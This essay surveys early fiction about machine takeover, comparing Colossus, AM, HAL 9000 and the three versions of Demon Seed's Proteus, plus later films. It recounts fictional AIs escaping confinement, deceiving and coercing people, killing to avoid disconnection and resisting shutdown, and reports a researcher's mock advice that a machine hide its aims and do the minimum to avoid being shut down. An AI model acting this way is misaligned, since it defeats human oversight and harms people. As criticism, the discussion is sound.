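# Demon Seed and early fiction about computers that seize control

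## Colossus, AM and HAL: three machines that take control, 1966 to 1970

*Demon Seed* (1973) is a science-fiction horror novel by the American writer Dean Koontz, who published a rewritten version in 1997. Donald Cammell directed a film of it in 1977. In the story, an artificial mind called Proteus escapes its laboratory, takes over an automated house and tries to give itself a human body. The novel belongs with three slightly older works: D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970; Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967); and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Stanley Kubrick's film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which the two men developed together. A reviewer for the horror-film site Daily Dead suspects that the *Demon Seed* film might not exist without the *Colossus* film, but grants that *2001* had already helped make such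 a film possible.

All four stories are about machine takeover, in which a machine gains control over people against their will. Proteus controls a house, HAL a spaceship, and Colossus and AM the whole planet. More importantly, the three older stories differ in how the machine gained its power and whether anyone could have taken it back.

Rebellious machines were an old theme by the 1960s. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial factory workers rise up and exterminate humanity. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to keep people from harm forbid every risky activity. AM follows in the tradition of Čapek's workers, while Colossus is much closer to Williamson's robots.

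By then, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, had also published a serious argument about ultraintelligent machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Writers now usually say superintelligence, meaning a machine mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

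Good then argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beats people at all such activities would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. History of Information ends its quotation there, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* includes the rest of the sentence, where Good adds that this holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelists wrote about this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

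Kubrick consulted Good about the computers in *2001*. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) recounts that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, also advised Kubrick and Clarke on the screenplay. In Clarke's novel, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. Clarke also used Turing's test to settle whether HAL thinks. Under the test, a machine is thinking if a person can talk with it at length and not tell its replies from a human's, and HAL passes "with ease". This did not seem far-fetched at the time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Still, very little of Good's argument reached the plot, since HAL never designs a successor, as Colossus does.

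### Colossus

Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, set the novel in the 1990s. The United States of North America has built a computer inside the Rocky Mountains and gives it sole charge of the country's nuclear missiles. The handover is meant to be permanent, on the reasoning that an unemotional, logical and impregnable machine ought to be safer than a frightened politician. The President is glad to be rid of the burden and brushes aside the doubts of Charles Forbin, the chief designer. In Sargent's film, a long sequence without dialogue shows Forbin himself switching on the machine and sealing it behind a belt of lethal radiation. The machine also has its own nuclear reactor. These precautions against Soviet sabotage protect it just as well from the people who installed it.

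The University of Southern California's essay on the film, *Colossus*, finds this premise hard to believe and the President "bizarrely complacent". The criticism of the President is fair, but the policy follows the logic of deterrence, since an enemy has to believe in retaliation that nobody can call off.

The takeover starts with Colossus doing its job. It reports that there is another system, and the Soviet Union then admits to having built Guardian, a defence computer of the same kind. American intelligence had seen signs of a large project without knowing what it was. Colossus asks for a connection to Guardian, and both governments agree. In the film, the President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers begin with elementary multiplication, which amuses the people watching. They move on to mathematics that no human being knows, and then to a shared language that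 nobody on either side can read. Strange Horizons' *Size* describes the growth of Colossus as exponential, and this is as near as any of the three stories comes to Good's intelligence explosion. However, Colossus mostly gains knowledge and does not rebuild itself during the crisis.

The two leaders fear that the computers are trading military secrets, so they cut the line. When they refuse the computers' demand to restore it, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. In the novel, neither machine will shoot the missiles down until the leaders reconnect them. The leaders give in and the machines destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, the connection is restored in time for Colossus to stop the missile aimed at Texas, but the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and the town beside it. The governments tell the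 press that a test went wrong and that a meteorite fell on Siberia.

From this point Colossus does not need to outwit anybody, because it can give an order and name the city it will destroy if people disobey. Under this threat, Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, whom the machines consider redundant, and Forbin submits to surveillance around the clock. He gets his only privacy by persuading Colossus that he needs nights alone with a mistress. His colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages to the rest of the team. The Southern California essay takes the scene in which Colossus watches her undress as a hint that the machine is learning desire. The plot gives Colossus a simpler reason to watch, since it correctly suspects a conspiracy, but a viewer who knows *Demon Seed* will recognise the arrangement of camera, bedroom and woman.

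The conspirators try to disarm the missiles and to overload the computer. Forbin reasons that the missiles are the machine's only source of power over people, so technicians start replacing the detonating mechanisms with dummies during routine maintenance. In the film, this is expected to take three years, but Colossus then orders both countries to re-aim their missiles at the rest of the world, which gives the technicians an excuse to open them all much sooner. Meanwhile, programmers feed the computer a doctored test program, but the overload fails and Colossus has those responsible shot. It has also been watching the work on the missiles. It waits until its worldwide broadcast to detonate two of them in their silos, explaining that people will learn by experience not to interfere. In the novel, it sets off the sabotaged warhead and sends a Soviet missile to Los Angeles as punishment.

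In the broadcast, Colossus offers humanity either peace with plenty and contentment or "the peace of unburied dead". It promises an end to war and a new age for the species under its absolute rule. It orders an even larger computer to be built on an island whose inhabitants must leave, the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete in the film. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it. In the film, Forbin answers "Never!" Jones ended the book less firmly, with "Never?".

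Critics disagree about Colossus's motives and about what happens to its partner, Guardian. The Southern California essay describes Colossus destroying Guardian, though in the film the synthetic voice announces that the two have become one. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as emotionless and arrogant, with "ambitions of its own". Colossus is plainly arrogant, but its ambitions are less certain, because almost everything it does can be read as taking its original job, preventing war, to its conclusion. Linking to the other side's computer helps prevent war, as does removing anyone who might disarm it and, eventually, governing everybody. This reading doesn't require a malfunction. The designers gave Colossus an aim and the means to enforce it, but didn't give anyone a way to correct either.

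### AM

Ellison's story came out in the March 1967 issue of the American magazine If and won a Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, the next year. It runs to about 6,500 words, but the takeover takes up only a few sentences of back story, which one prisoner tells another to pass the time. A third world war between the United States, the Soviet Union and China has grown too large for human staffs to direct, so each country builds an underground computer, an "Allied Mastercomputer" or AM, to run its share of the fighting. After the machines spread through the planet, one becomes conscious and the three merge. The merged AM kills everyone except four men and one woman.

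When the story opens, AM has kept these five alive for 109 years to torture them. It starves and injures them, alters their bodies and minds, and prevents them from killing themselves. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* names HAL and the Terminator among its examples of dangerous fictional machines, and identifies contempt or rage against the makers as common in such stories. Of the three machines here, only AM fits this pattern, since Colossus is condescending and HAL, as Clarke wrote it, is frightened.

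Ted, the narrator, believes AM's hatred arose because its builders accidentally gave it a mind and nothing to do with that mind but fight: "He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong." The machine has enormous power inside its own body but cannot leave it. Ellison gave much the same explanation forty-six years later. In *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (Toperzer, 2013), he compared AM to an unloved child whose family ignores it. AM has great powers and a planet's interior to itself, but "it can't go anywhere, it can't do anything, it's trapped".

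The same interview contains two other explanations, which are hard to reconcile with that one. Ellison also called AM a figure for God, or rather for a universe in which lottery wins and cancer come at random, so that its cruelty needs no motive. He also said that people had programmed AM only to make war, and that this program turned it on its creators once its three parts joined up. On this last account, the extermination is close to what Colossus does, because AM carries out an order further than anyone wanted, and its hatred explains only what it does to the survivors. The story does not make clear which explanation is right. Nearly everything a reader knows about AM comes from Ted, who insists that the machine has left his mind alone when it plainly has not. Ellison called him psychotic and said that anything he reports may be a delusion.

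In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a 1974 essay on AM and HAL, John B. Ower argues that envy lies behind AM's hatred. AM mimics eating and excretion, meddles with its prisoners' sex lives and surrounds them with decay, which Ower takes as signs that it longs for a living body. He thinks it envies their ability to die most of all, and he interprets its removal of parts of its own circuitry as failed attempts at suicide. Some of this Freudian reading is strained, but it explains the ending better than sadism alone would.

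That ending begins when the prisoners, after walking for weeks to some ice caves in search of canned food, find the cans but have nothing to open them with. Benny, a scientist whom AM has turned into something like an ape, goes mad with hunger and starts to eat the face of Gorrister, another prisoner. Ted realizes that AM has stopped them from killing themselves but cannot react fast enough to stop them from killing each other. He stabs Benny and Gorrister with a spike of ice. Ellen, the only woman, kills Nimdok, the fourth man, and Ted then kills her. AM can prolong life indefinitely but cannot bring back the dead, so it can no longer harm the four. It takes out its fury on Ted, turning him into a soft, slow creature that has no mouth and cannot harm itself. Ellison described the killings to Toperzer as "an act of great mercy", the one thing in the story that the machine does not control.

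Nobody in the story tries to switch AM off, and it is hard to see who could. The people who might have known how are dead, and the survivors live inside the machine. Before the takeover, the three governments building the machines must at some point have been able to stop, but they were at war with one another, and each had a reason not to stop first.

### HAL 9000

HAL is the computer aboard *Discovery*, a ship on its way to Jupiter in the film and to Saturn in the novel. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL controls the air, the doors, the small work pods, the radio antenna and the machinery that keeps the hibernating astronauts alive. HAL is pleasant company, and everyone sees the arrangement as a convenience on a long journey rather than as handing over power.

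In the film, the trouble starts when HAL asks Bowman whether he has misgivings about the mission and mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a psychological report on the crew. HAL agrees, then immediately announces that a unit in the antenna will fail within three days. Bowman brings the unit in and finds nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake, but HAL blames the discrepancy on "human error" and proposes that they put the unit back and let it fail.

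Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk. They test whether HAL can hear them by ordering it to turn the pod, and it does not respond. They agree to disconnect the computer's higher functions if the unit works after all, but HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes out to replace the unit, HAL drives a pod at him and sends him tumbling into space. Bowman leaves in another pod to recover him, forgetting his helmet. While he is gone, HAL turns off the sleepers' life support, then refuses to let Bowman back in, on the ground that the mission is "too important" for HAL to let him put it at risk. Bowman blows the pod's hatch and crosses the vacuum into an emergency airlock, which he can open by hand. He then climbs into the computer's core and removes its memory modules one at a time. HAL pleads, says that it is afraid, loses its faculties and finally sings "Daisy Bell",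 which Clarke had heard a real computer perform in the early 1960s.

A recorded briefing then plays. Mission Control had known for months that an object buried on the Moon was made by an alien intelligence, and HAL was the only one on board who had been told. The film explains no more than this, leaving open whether the fault report was an error or a lie, and whether HAL kills to save the mission or to save itself. Kubrick's HAL says that the mission matters too much, but it also says that it is afraid.

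Clarke's novel answers these questions and tells the events differently, without the lip-reading. Controllers on Earth are about to recommend disconnection when the antenna swings away and the message breaks off. HAL kills Poole outside the ship. When Bowman starts waking the others, HAL objects. Bowman threatens to disconnect it, and HAL opens the airlocks and lets out the ship's air. Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spacesuit.

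In the novel, the cause is two orders that HAL cannot both obey. Its purpose is to give accurate information, but for security reasons it must hide the aim of the voyage from the two people it talks to all day. It develops what "in a human being, would have been called guilt". The radio link with Earth sustains the conflict, so HAL tries to break the link. To do this it has to tell outright lies, which make the conflict worse. Ower notes that HAL begins to hesitate before it speaks, which is remarkable in so fast a machine. When HAL is then threatened with disconnection, it takes this for death because it has never been unconscious.

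Ower puts much of the blame on the designers. The first block Bowman pulls out in the novel is labelled "cognitive feedback", which Ower takes to be a system for checking calculations. HAL could monitor its arithmetic but could not notice its own distress, and nobody had told it that disconnection is reversible. Clarke used religious terms, writing that "a snake had entered his electronic Eden", and Ower connects this to the doctrine of the Fall, with human beings passing their own corruption on to what they make. Ellison, an atheist, said something similar when he told Toperzer that AM had all of man's flaws built in. HAL's flaw is fairly specific, though, and comes from a decision to make a machine built for candour keep a secret from the crew.

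Clarke returned to the question in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), in which a later expedition reaches the abandoned ship. HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and works out what went wrong. His diagnosis keeps the contradictory orders of the 1968 version but drops most of the guilt. HAL was built to process information "without distortion or concealment" but was also ordered to conceal information, which led to a state Chandra calls a Hofstadter-Moebius loop. Killing the crew resolved the conflict, because HAL could obey both commands if there was nobody left to deceive. This explanation is tidier than the 1968 version, in which HAL acts largely out of fear, and it has become the standard account of HAL. Clarke wrote it fourteen years after the film, however. The film's hint about rumours and its final briefing are consistent with his explanation, but nothing on screen confirms it.

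In Clarke and Kubrick's earliest draft, HAL was a roughly humanoid robot named Socrates. As a demonstration for a visiting senator, its designer tells it to cut off the oxygen of two hibernating men. Socrates refuses, citing Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. The finished HAL has no such rule and kills the hibernating crew members without being ordered to.

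HAL is the only one of the three machines that a person can shut down. Its builders put its higher functions in removable blocks, in a room that a person can enter, and left one airlock outside its control. Even so, Bowman reaches the room only because HAL has failed to kill him. In *2010*, the expedition needs HAL to fire *Discovery*'s engines before it abandons the ship to destruction. In the 1984 film, the crew lies to HAL about the ship's fate until Chandra confesses. In the novel, Chandra tells HAL the truth from the start, and HAL carries out the burn.

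## Demon Seed in three versions: 1973, 1977 and 1997

Unlike Colossus, AM and HAL, which start with power that people have given them, Proteus has to gain its own. In each version of *Demon Seed*, it does this by taking over the house of a woman who lives alone.

### The 1973 novel

Koontz wrote *Demon Seed* in 1972 and called it *House of Night*. Koontz (2010) says in *DEMON SEED From the Author* that the publisher at Bantam thought this title sounded like a gothic romance, while the editor thought it sounded like a story about a brothel. Bantam published the book as a 95-cent paperback in June 1973. It was one of six novels Koontz published that year, and the prose is obviously rushed, according to The Bedlam Files, a review site that compares all three versions.

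The heroine, Susan Abramson, seldom leaves the mansion she inherited. An uncle abused her when she was a child, and she is afraid of men. A computer runs the house. Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed* quotes the scholar Valerie Broege, who describes this home computer as a kind of father and lover, built to make Susan feel safe and happy. Proteus first takes over this computer, which Susan already trusts.

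Proteus then seals the doors and windows. It uses metal tendrils to perform medical tests on Susan and to rape her repeatedly, and it controls her further through hypnotic suggestion. It also crushes a man to death when he comes to the house. It wants a son it can transfer its knowledge and personality to. When the first pregnancy ends in a miscarriage, it forces a second on her. By then it believes that it loves her, and it wants the child's body partly to have sex with her.

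Broege writes that Susan damages Proteus badly enough to get free, which is compatible with The Bedlam Files' complaint about an implausible last-minute rescue. The book ends by warning that people, busy quarreling over race and philosophy, had overlooked a larger threat, "the machine".

The chapters alternate between Susan's point of view and Proteus's, as the horror historian Stephen Bissette notes in a passage reprinted in Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Film)*. Koontz kept only one of the two when he rewrote the book.

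### The 1977 film

Screenwriters Robert Jaffe and Roger O. Hirson kept the premise but changed nearly everything else. Susan Harris, played by Julie Christie, is a child psychologist who is not afraid to leave the house. Her husband Alex designed both Proteus IV and the automated home. Their daughter has died of leukaemia, and they are separating.

Mining companies, financial firms and the military have paid for Proteus, and they allow it to spend a fifth of its time on pure research. Within four days it finds a treatment for leukaemia, and a manager immediately asks about the patent. The sponsors also want a plan for mining the sea floor, but Proteus refuses because the mining would kill enormous numbers of sea creatures.

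Proteus also asks Alex for a terminal of its own so that it can study human beings. When he refuses, it asks, "Dr Harris, when are you going to let me out of this box?" Alex bursts out laughing, and Proteus plays the laugh back to him on a screen. He switches off the link, but he has forgotten about the terminal in his basement, which Frame Rated identifies as the machine's only connection to the outside. Writers on AI also use the word "box" for keeping an AI cut off from the outside world so that it can act only through its operators.

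Proteus takes control of the house through Alfred, the program Alex has already set up to run the doors, shutters, alarms, heating and kitchen. It also takes over Joshua, a robot arm on a motorised wheelchair. It then builds a much stronger body in the basement workshop out of hinged metal triangles, which can fold into almost any shape. Finally, it locks Susan in and cuts off her communications.

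Alex's colleague Walter Gabler visits the house to check on Susan. Proteus shows him a synthetic image of her, with her face and voice, that tells him all is well. Frame Rated compares this to a deepfake. Gabler leaves but is suspicious, and when he comes back the folding machine kills him.

Proteus could impregnate Susan by force at any time, but it wants her to love the child, so it spends much of the film trying to break her resistance. When she throws her breakfast at its camera lenses, it heats the kitchen until she collapses. When she threatens to kill herself with a knife, it threatens Amy, a young patient who has come to the door. Susan watches a screen that shows Amy being electrocuted, and she drops the knife. Proteus then reveals that it faked the images and Amy is unharmed, but says it would kill ten thousand children to have its own.

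SF Encyclopedia's *Demon Seed* calls Proteus's impregnation of Susan rape. Frame Rated describes her as eventually consenting "under prolonged duress", but a prisoner who gives in to threats like these has not consented. Susan gives birth after 28 days, and Proteus puts the baby in an incubator.

Meanwhile, Alex's colleagues discover that Proteus has been using a telescope array without permission, and they decide to shut Proteus down. Alex guesses that it has also been in his house and goes home. Proteus tells the couple to leave the incubator closed for five days, then destroys itself. Susan tries to kill the child, and Alex tries to stop her. A creature in a metal shell climbs out of the incubator and falls over. The shell covers a girl who looks exactly like their dead daughter, and she says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice.

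Proteus has planned this from the start because it expects people to switch off a machine but hesitate to kill a child. It is right, at least about Alex and Susan. McKenzie points out in *Enter the Blue Void* that the attempt to destroy the creature stops as soon as its human face appears.

Reviewers disagreed about the film. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* found it "ponderously silly" and Rex Reed called it "pure trash", but *Variety* congratulated everyone involved, and Kevin Thomas of the *Los Angeles Times* praised its style and intelligence. Later opinion is also mixed. SF Encyclopedia credits the film with some bravado for not hiding its tasteless subtext. Splice Today calls it a low-tech version of Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and says the comparison shows how conventional the film is.

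Koontz thought the 1977 film was good and solid, and blamed the studio for selling it as a sex film. One San Francisco critic also complained about the marketing, but for wrongly presenting the film as horror. Koontz especially enjoys remembering the reviewers who found the plot absurd because no one, not even an AI pioneer, would ever have a computer at home.

The film did mediocre business, and *Star Wars* opened about two months later. The novel did far better. In April 1977, Bantam reprinted it for the first time since its 1973 publication, adding photographs from the film. Koontz puts worldwide paperback sales at nearly two million copies in one year.

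### Threats, bluffs and an honest refusal

The AI researcher David Pynadath discussed the film in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2008), a series of mock advice for machines planning to take over. Most of the series is jokes, but his analysis of tactics is good. He recommends a house like the Harrises' to any evil AI, particularly for its assistive technology, because a robot arm on a wheelchair can hold a prisoner down but would not alarm a curious visitor.

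Pynadath also treats the struggle with Susan as a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do. A threat works only if the other side believes it. Proteus carries out its early threats, so Susan has good reason to believe the later ones, and a simulated death is then enough to make her obey. Pynadath's view that Proteus sees through Susan's threat to kill herself and ignores it is less convincing. In the scene as McKenzie describes it, Proteus threatens Amy to make Susan put down the knife, which suggests that it takes the danger seriously.

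Pynadath sees idealism as Proteus's design flaw. By openly refusing to help with the mining, Proteus gives its owners a reason to shut it down. He suggests that a more practical machine would have done the minimum its sponsors required and kept enough time for its own projects. The advice is funny, but it also points to an oddity in Proteus, which skillfully deceives Gabler and Susan yet is frank with the people who control its power supply.

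### Whose side is the film on?

McKenzie takes the refusal seriously as a moral position and asks why it does not extend to Susan. Alex's team gave laboratory apes leukaemia to find a treatment, and his sponsors would wipe out sea life for metal. Proteus applies the same reasoning to human beings, whom it sees as lesser creatures. McKenzie also argues that Proteus acts emotionally throughout, despite its talk of reason. Cammell links it visually to Susan through its blue lights and her blue eyes and clothes.

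Feminist critics have focused on the house. Isaacson (2025), in *The tradwife-ghost in the machine*, notes that Alex fills it with devices and never explains to Susan how they work, so he still controls the house after he moves out. Isaacson draws on the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who argued that household technology tended to keep women in their traditional roles because the men who designed it knew little about housework and did not try to change how it was divided between the sexes. In the film, Proteus tortures Susan in the kitchen that was supposed to save her work.

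Faber (2013), in *From Star Trek to Siri*, a dissertation on computer voices, groups Proteus with Colossus. Faber finds that male-voiced computers in 1970s films tend to act either as sons to their programmers or as all-knowing fathers, and that both roles support patriarchy. Proteus plays both, since it rebels against Alex and then fathers a child. The University of Southern California's essay on *Demon Seed (1977)* also connects the film with Colossus. Both directors show an undressed woman through the computer's cameras, which invites the audience to enjoy the spying.

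The main dispute is over whether the film condemns what Proteus does. Isaacson thinks it begins to and then stops. Cammell accompanies the rape with romantic music and a long abstract light show, and Christie looks calm and dreamy. At the end, Alex holds the child while Susan looks on, and the family is reunited against her will. Isaacson argues that this ending forces Susan into the role of a "tradwife", recent slang for a woman who embraces being a traditional housewife.

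The film scholar Christine Cornea offers a partial defence in another passage that Collecting Koontz reprints. Within the story, Proteus produces the light show to seduce and pacify an unwilling victim. On this reading, the sense of wonder is another manipulation, like the faked death of Amy. This explains the rape scene but not the last shot, in which the camera moves into the child's eye and shows the same imagery there. Isaacson's argument is stronger, because by then Proteus has no one left to persuade and the wonder can only be Cammell's.

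### The 1997 rewrite

Koontz reread the novel when Berkley Books was preparing to reissue it, and decided it was "more a clever idea than it was a novel". The technology had also dated. He rewrote the whole book, as he was doing with other early work, and got no extra money for it. He told Publishers Weekly in *Making the Past Perfect* (1998) that ego was one motive and that the originals were "not quite adequate" for readers paying eight dollars.

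Proteus narrates the whole of the 1997 version in its own defence. Susan has already beaten it, and it begs her ex-husband, Alex, to restore its senses, promising in return to end war, poverty, disease and ageing. Everything the reader learns about Susan comes from the machine that imprisoned her. Proteus insists that it is truthful, modest and opposed to violence, and it blames her for whatever it "had" to do. Fraser Sherman's *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* finds the voice "pitch-perfect", that of an obvious monster who thinks himself reasonable, and prefers the book to the film because Koontz does not take Proteus's side. The Bedlam Files finds the narration dreary and regrets the loss of the 1973 version's strangeness.

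Proteus explains its behaviour in a line collected in Goodreads' *Demon Seed Quotes*: "I think; therefore, I feel. I feel; therefore, I need." It tells Alex he should have foreseen that a conscious machine was bound to develop emotions and wants. It also says it is male because 96 per cent of the scientists and mathematicians on the project were men. None of these inferences is secure, since a machine might think without feeling, and its designers' sex need not give it a sex. Proteus is anthropomorphising itself, that is, ascribing human motives, such as hatred or lust, to something that may not have them. It has an obvious interest in doing so, because needs would excuse what it did.

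Susan is now a virtual reality designer who lives in seclusion. Her father abused her when she was a child, and she has written simulations in which she can stand up to him. According to TV Tropes, a simulation of his threats to kill her gives her the courage to fight Proteus.

In the 1997 version, Proteus works through a man named Shenk instead of tendrils. The Bedlam Files calls Shenk a reanimated corpse, but this appears to be a mistake. Mawr Gorshin's *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* (2025), which follows the book chapter by chapter, describes a living convict whom Proteus breaks out of prison and then barely allows to eat or sleep. TV Tropes adds that Proteus controls him through experimental implants in his brain, and Fraser Sherman also describes a "mind-controlled human". The Bedlam Files is also wrong that Susan is unmolested in this version. Proteus uses Shenk to beat her and impregnate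 her by force, and according to Mawr Gorshin she is four weeks pregnant in chapter 23.

Shenk, Proteus's servant, is Koontz's best addition to the plot, because he gives Proteus a control problem of its own. Shenk resists, and to keep him manageable, Proteus has to let him murder Fritz Arling, Susan's major-domo. Proteus then denies responsibility for the killing. It never notices that it is treating Shenk as carelessly as Alex treated Proteus.

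Susan wins by falsely reassuring Proteus, as it had falsely reassured Gabler. She pretends to accept her role as its companion and asks to be present when it moves its mind into the child. She has worked out where the power comes from, and she pulls the plugs before Shenk can reach her. The basement goes dark, but she finds a surgical instrument from memory and kills him. The incubator falls over. The child never receives Proteus's mind.

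The book stops mid-sentence, as Proteus is saying that people would surely not be so unreasonable as to deactivate it for good. According to Collecting Koontz, so many readers thought pages were missing that booksellers received a letter on Koontz's letterhead explaining that the text was complete.

Koontz reversed the shutdown in a sequel, "Friend of Man and Woman", which has a 2021 copyright. In it, a computer enthusiast switches Proteus back on, and Proteus, which thinks of this as its resurrection, terrorises him. "Collecting Koontz's *Friend of Man and Woman*" dates the audio edition to 5 April 2022 and the print edition to that June.

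### What Koontz thought the story was about

In his 2010 essay, Koontz presents the rewritten book as a dry comedy about intellectuals. The machine is brilliant but has no common sense, and it is ready to sacrifice anyone to a single big idea. He compares it to "utopian intellectuals" from Marx and Freud to Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He also calls the computer Prometheus, probably by mistake, since that is the name of the research project in the novel.

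He adds that the machine could not kill "a tiny fraction" of the people that a human who builds a utopian movement could. This nearly reverses the moral of the 1973 version, in which people fought over ideas and missed the danger of the machine. The remark is fair as a description of Proteus, which controls only one house and kills very few people. It would be a poor argument about machines in general, and Colossus, which controls two countries' missiles, is a counterexample from fiction.

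Koontz's later comments on technology concern people who want to become more like machines. Mind Matters' *Human Exceptionalism is a Central Theme for Novelist Dean Koontz* reports on a 2022 podcast in which he discussed transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He expected a transhumanist civilisation to be "cold, heartless, and self-involved". That description fits Proteus equally well, although Proteus wants the opposite change, from machine to flesh.

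### Proteus beside Colossus, HAL and AM

*Demon Seed* is smaller in scale than stories about the fate of the world. Proteus controls the doors, heating and telephone in Susan's house, which is enough to imprison her without missiles. HAL has similar control over its crew, but they are on a spacecraft, while Susan is in her own home with a street outside.

The escape is also new among these four stories. The American and Soviet governments connect Colossus to Guardian on purpose, and HAL tries to cut its link with Earth. Alex refuses Proteus a way out and wrongly thinks it is confined, because he has forgotten one of the terminals. The escape is only partial, since Proteus still depends on hardware that people can switch off.

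That dependence helps to explain the third peculiarity, the wish for a body. Ower saw a similar longing in AM, but AM responds only by tormenting people who have bodies, while Proteus plans to get one. In both novels, a body would give Proteus sensation and sex. In the film, it would also give Proteus protection, and there the plan succeeds.

| | Proteus | Colossus | HAL 9000 | AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
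| **Aim** | To live in a human body through a child | To prevent war, and then to govern humanity | To complete the mission under conflicting orders, in Clarke's account | To fight a war, and then to torture the survivors |
| **Power handed over** | Research work only; the house belongs to another program, Alfred | Sole control of American nuclear missiles | The ship's air, doors, pods and life support | Command of a world war, split among three machines |
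| **Route to control** | A forgotten terminal, then the house's own systems | A link with Guardian, then nuclear threats | Killing the crew with the systems it already runs | The three machines merge and exterminate nearly everyone |
| **Remaining human check** | The power supply | None that works; sabotage of the warheads fails | Removable memory blocks and a hand-operated airlock | None over the machine; the prisoners can only kill one another |
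| **Ending** | 1973: Susan gets free. 1977: it survives in the child. 1997: Susan unplugs it | It rules the world | Bowman disconnects it; a later expedition restarts it | Four prisoners die, and Ted is left alive and helpless |

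## How the stories entered the popular picture of AI

HAL is the only one of the four machines that most people could recognise from a few seconds of sound. "If AI has a voice, it's HAL 9000's," Jake Coyle and Lindsey Bahr wrote in the Associated Press' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a list of ten films about AI. The actor Douglas Rain voiced HAL, and his tone stays calm while HAL kills the crew. The popular image of HAL also includes a round lens with a red light in it, which gives the bodiless computer something close to a face.

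The Associated Press calls AUTO, the autopilot of humanity's cruise ship in *WALL-E* (2008), "very HAL-like", a reference to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In "House of Whacks", part of a 2001 Halloween episode of *The Simpsons*, an automated house falls in love with Marge Simpson and tries to kill her husband. The plot parodies *Demon Seed*, but the house has HAL's red eye.

Retellings have also made HAL colder than it was. SF Encyclopedia calls HAL neurotic, which fits the frightened machine in Clarke's novel. But *Die 15 besten Science-Fiction-Filme über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Schotzger, 2026), an Austrian list of films, describes HAL's decision that the crew is expendable as nothing personal, just logical, a description that fits Colossus better.

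AM's story has never been made into a feature film. Ellison helped turn it into a computer game in 1995 and voiced AM himself, but hateful machines have remained a less common image than calculating ones. The most similar character in a famous film is probably Agent Smith in *The Matrix* (1999), a program that hates humans and wants to escape the simulated world it polices. The machines in that film also keep people alive inside a system they control, but they do it for energy, using people as "living batteries", as Staniforth (2026) puts it in *5 Great Movies Where An Evil AI Successfully Destroys The World*. Smith's resentment closely resembles AM's, but that alone doesn't show that the film-makers borrowed it.

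### The defence computer after Colossus

The same caution applies to the computer that runs a country's missiles and will not let anyone switch it off. In *WarGames* (1983), a drill reveals that many American officers would not turn their launch keys, so the military gives the job to a computer called WOPR. A teenager breaks into it by telephone and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. WOPR cannot tell the game from a real war and tries to win. It gives up only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

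Skynet first appears in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), where a soldier from the future describes a defence network that "got smart" and decided to exterminate people on every side. The Associated Press summary includes an attempt to shut Skynet down, which comes from the 1991 sequel. In that film, Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its operators.

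The off switch fails for a different reason in each case. Forbin seals Colossus in behind radiation. Nobody dares unplug WOPR because the computers in the missile silos would interpret its silence as the destruction of headquarters and launch. Skynet strikes first. The computers' aims also differ. Colossus wants living subjects, WOPR wants only to finish the game, and Skynet wants people gone, which makes it closer to AM before AM began keeping prisoners.

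Critics have often treated this resemblance as evidence of influence. E. C. McMullen Jr.'s 2000 review of *Colossus* calls the film's influence powerful and invites readers to replace "Skynet" with "Colossus" when they next watch the *Terminator* films. Daily Dead suggests more cautiously that without *Colossus* there "may not be" a *WarGames*. McMullen's substitution works quite well, but it only shows that the premises match. The film-makers could also have found the premise in the news. American air defence had relied on computers since the 1950s, and in November 1979 a training tape loaded by mistake showed its operators what looked like a full Soviet attack.

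The University of Southern California's essay *Colossus* links the 1970 film to anxiety about networks of "electronic brains", noting that it opened a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. That anxiety may explain how audiences took the film, but not where the idea of linked computers came from, because Jones had already connected two computers in his 1966 novel.

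Ellison complained that *The Terminator* drew on his television writing for *The Outer Limits*, in particular "Soldier" (1964), in which two fighters from a future war land in the present. Cameron rejected the accusation, but the companies behind the film settled, and later copies acknowledge Ellison's works. Because the dispute was about time-travelling soldiers, the credit is not evidence that Skynet was derived from AM.

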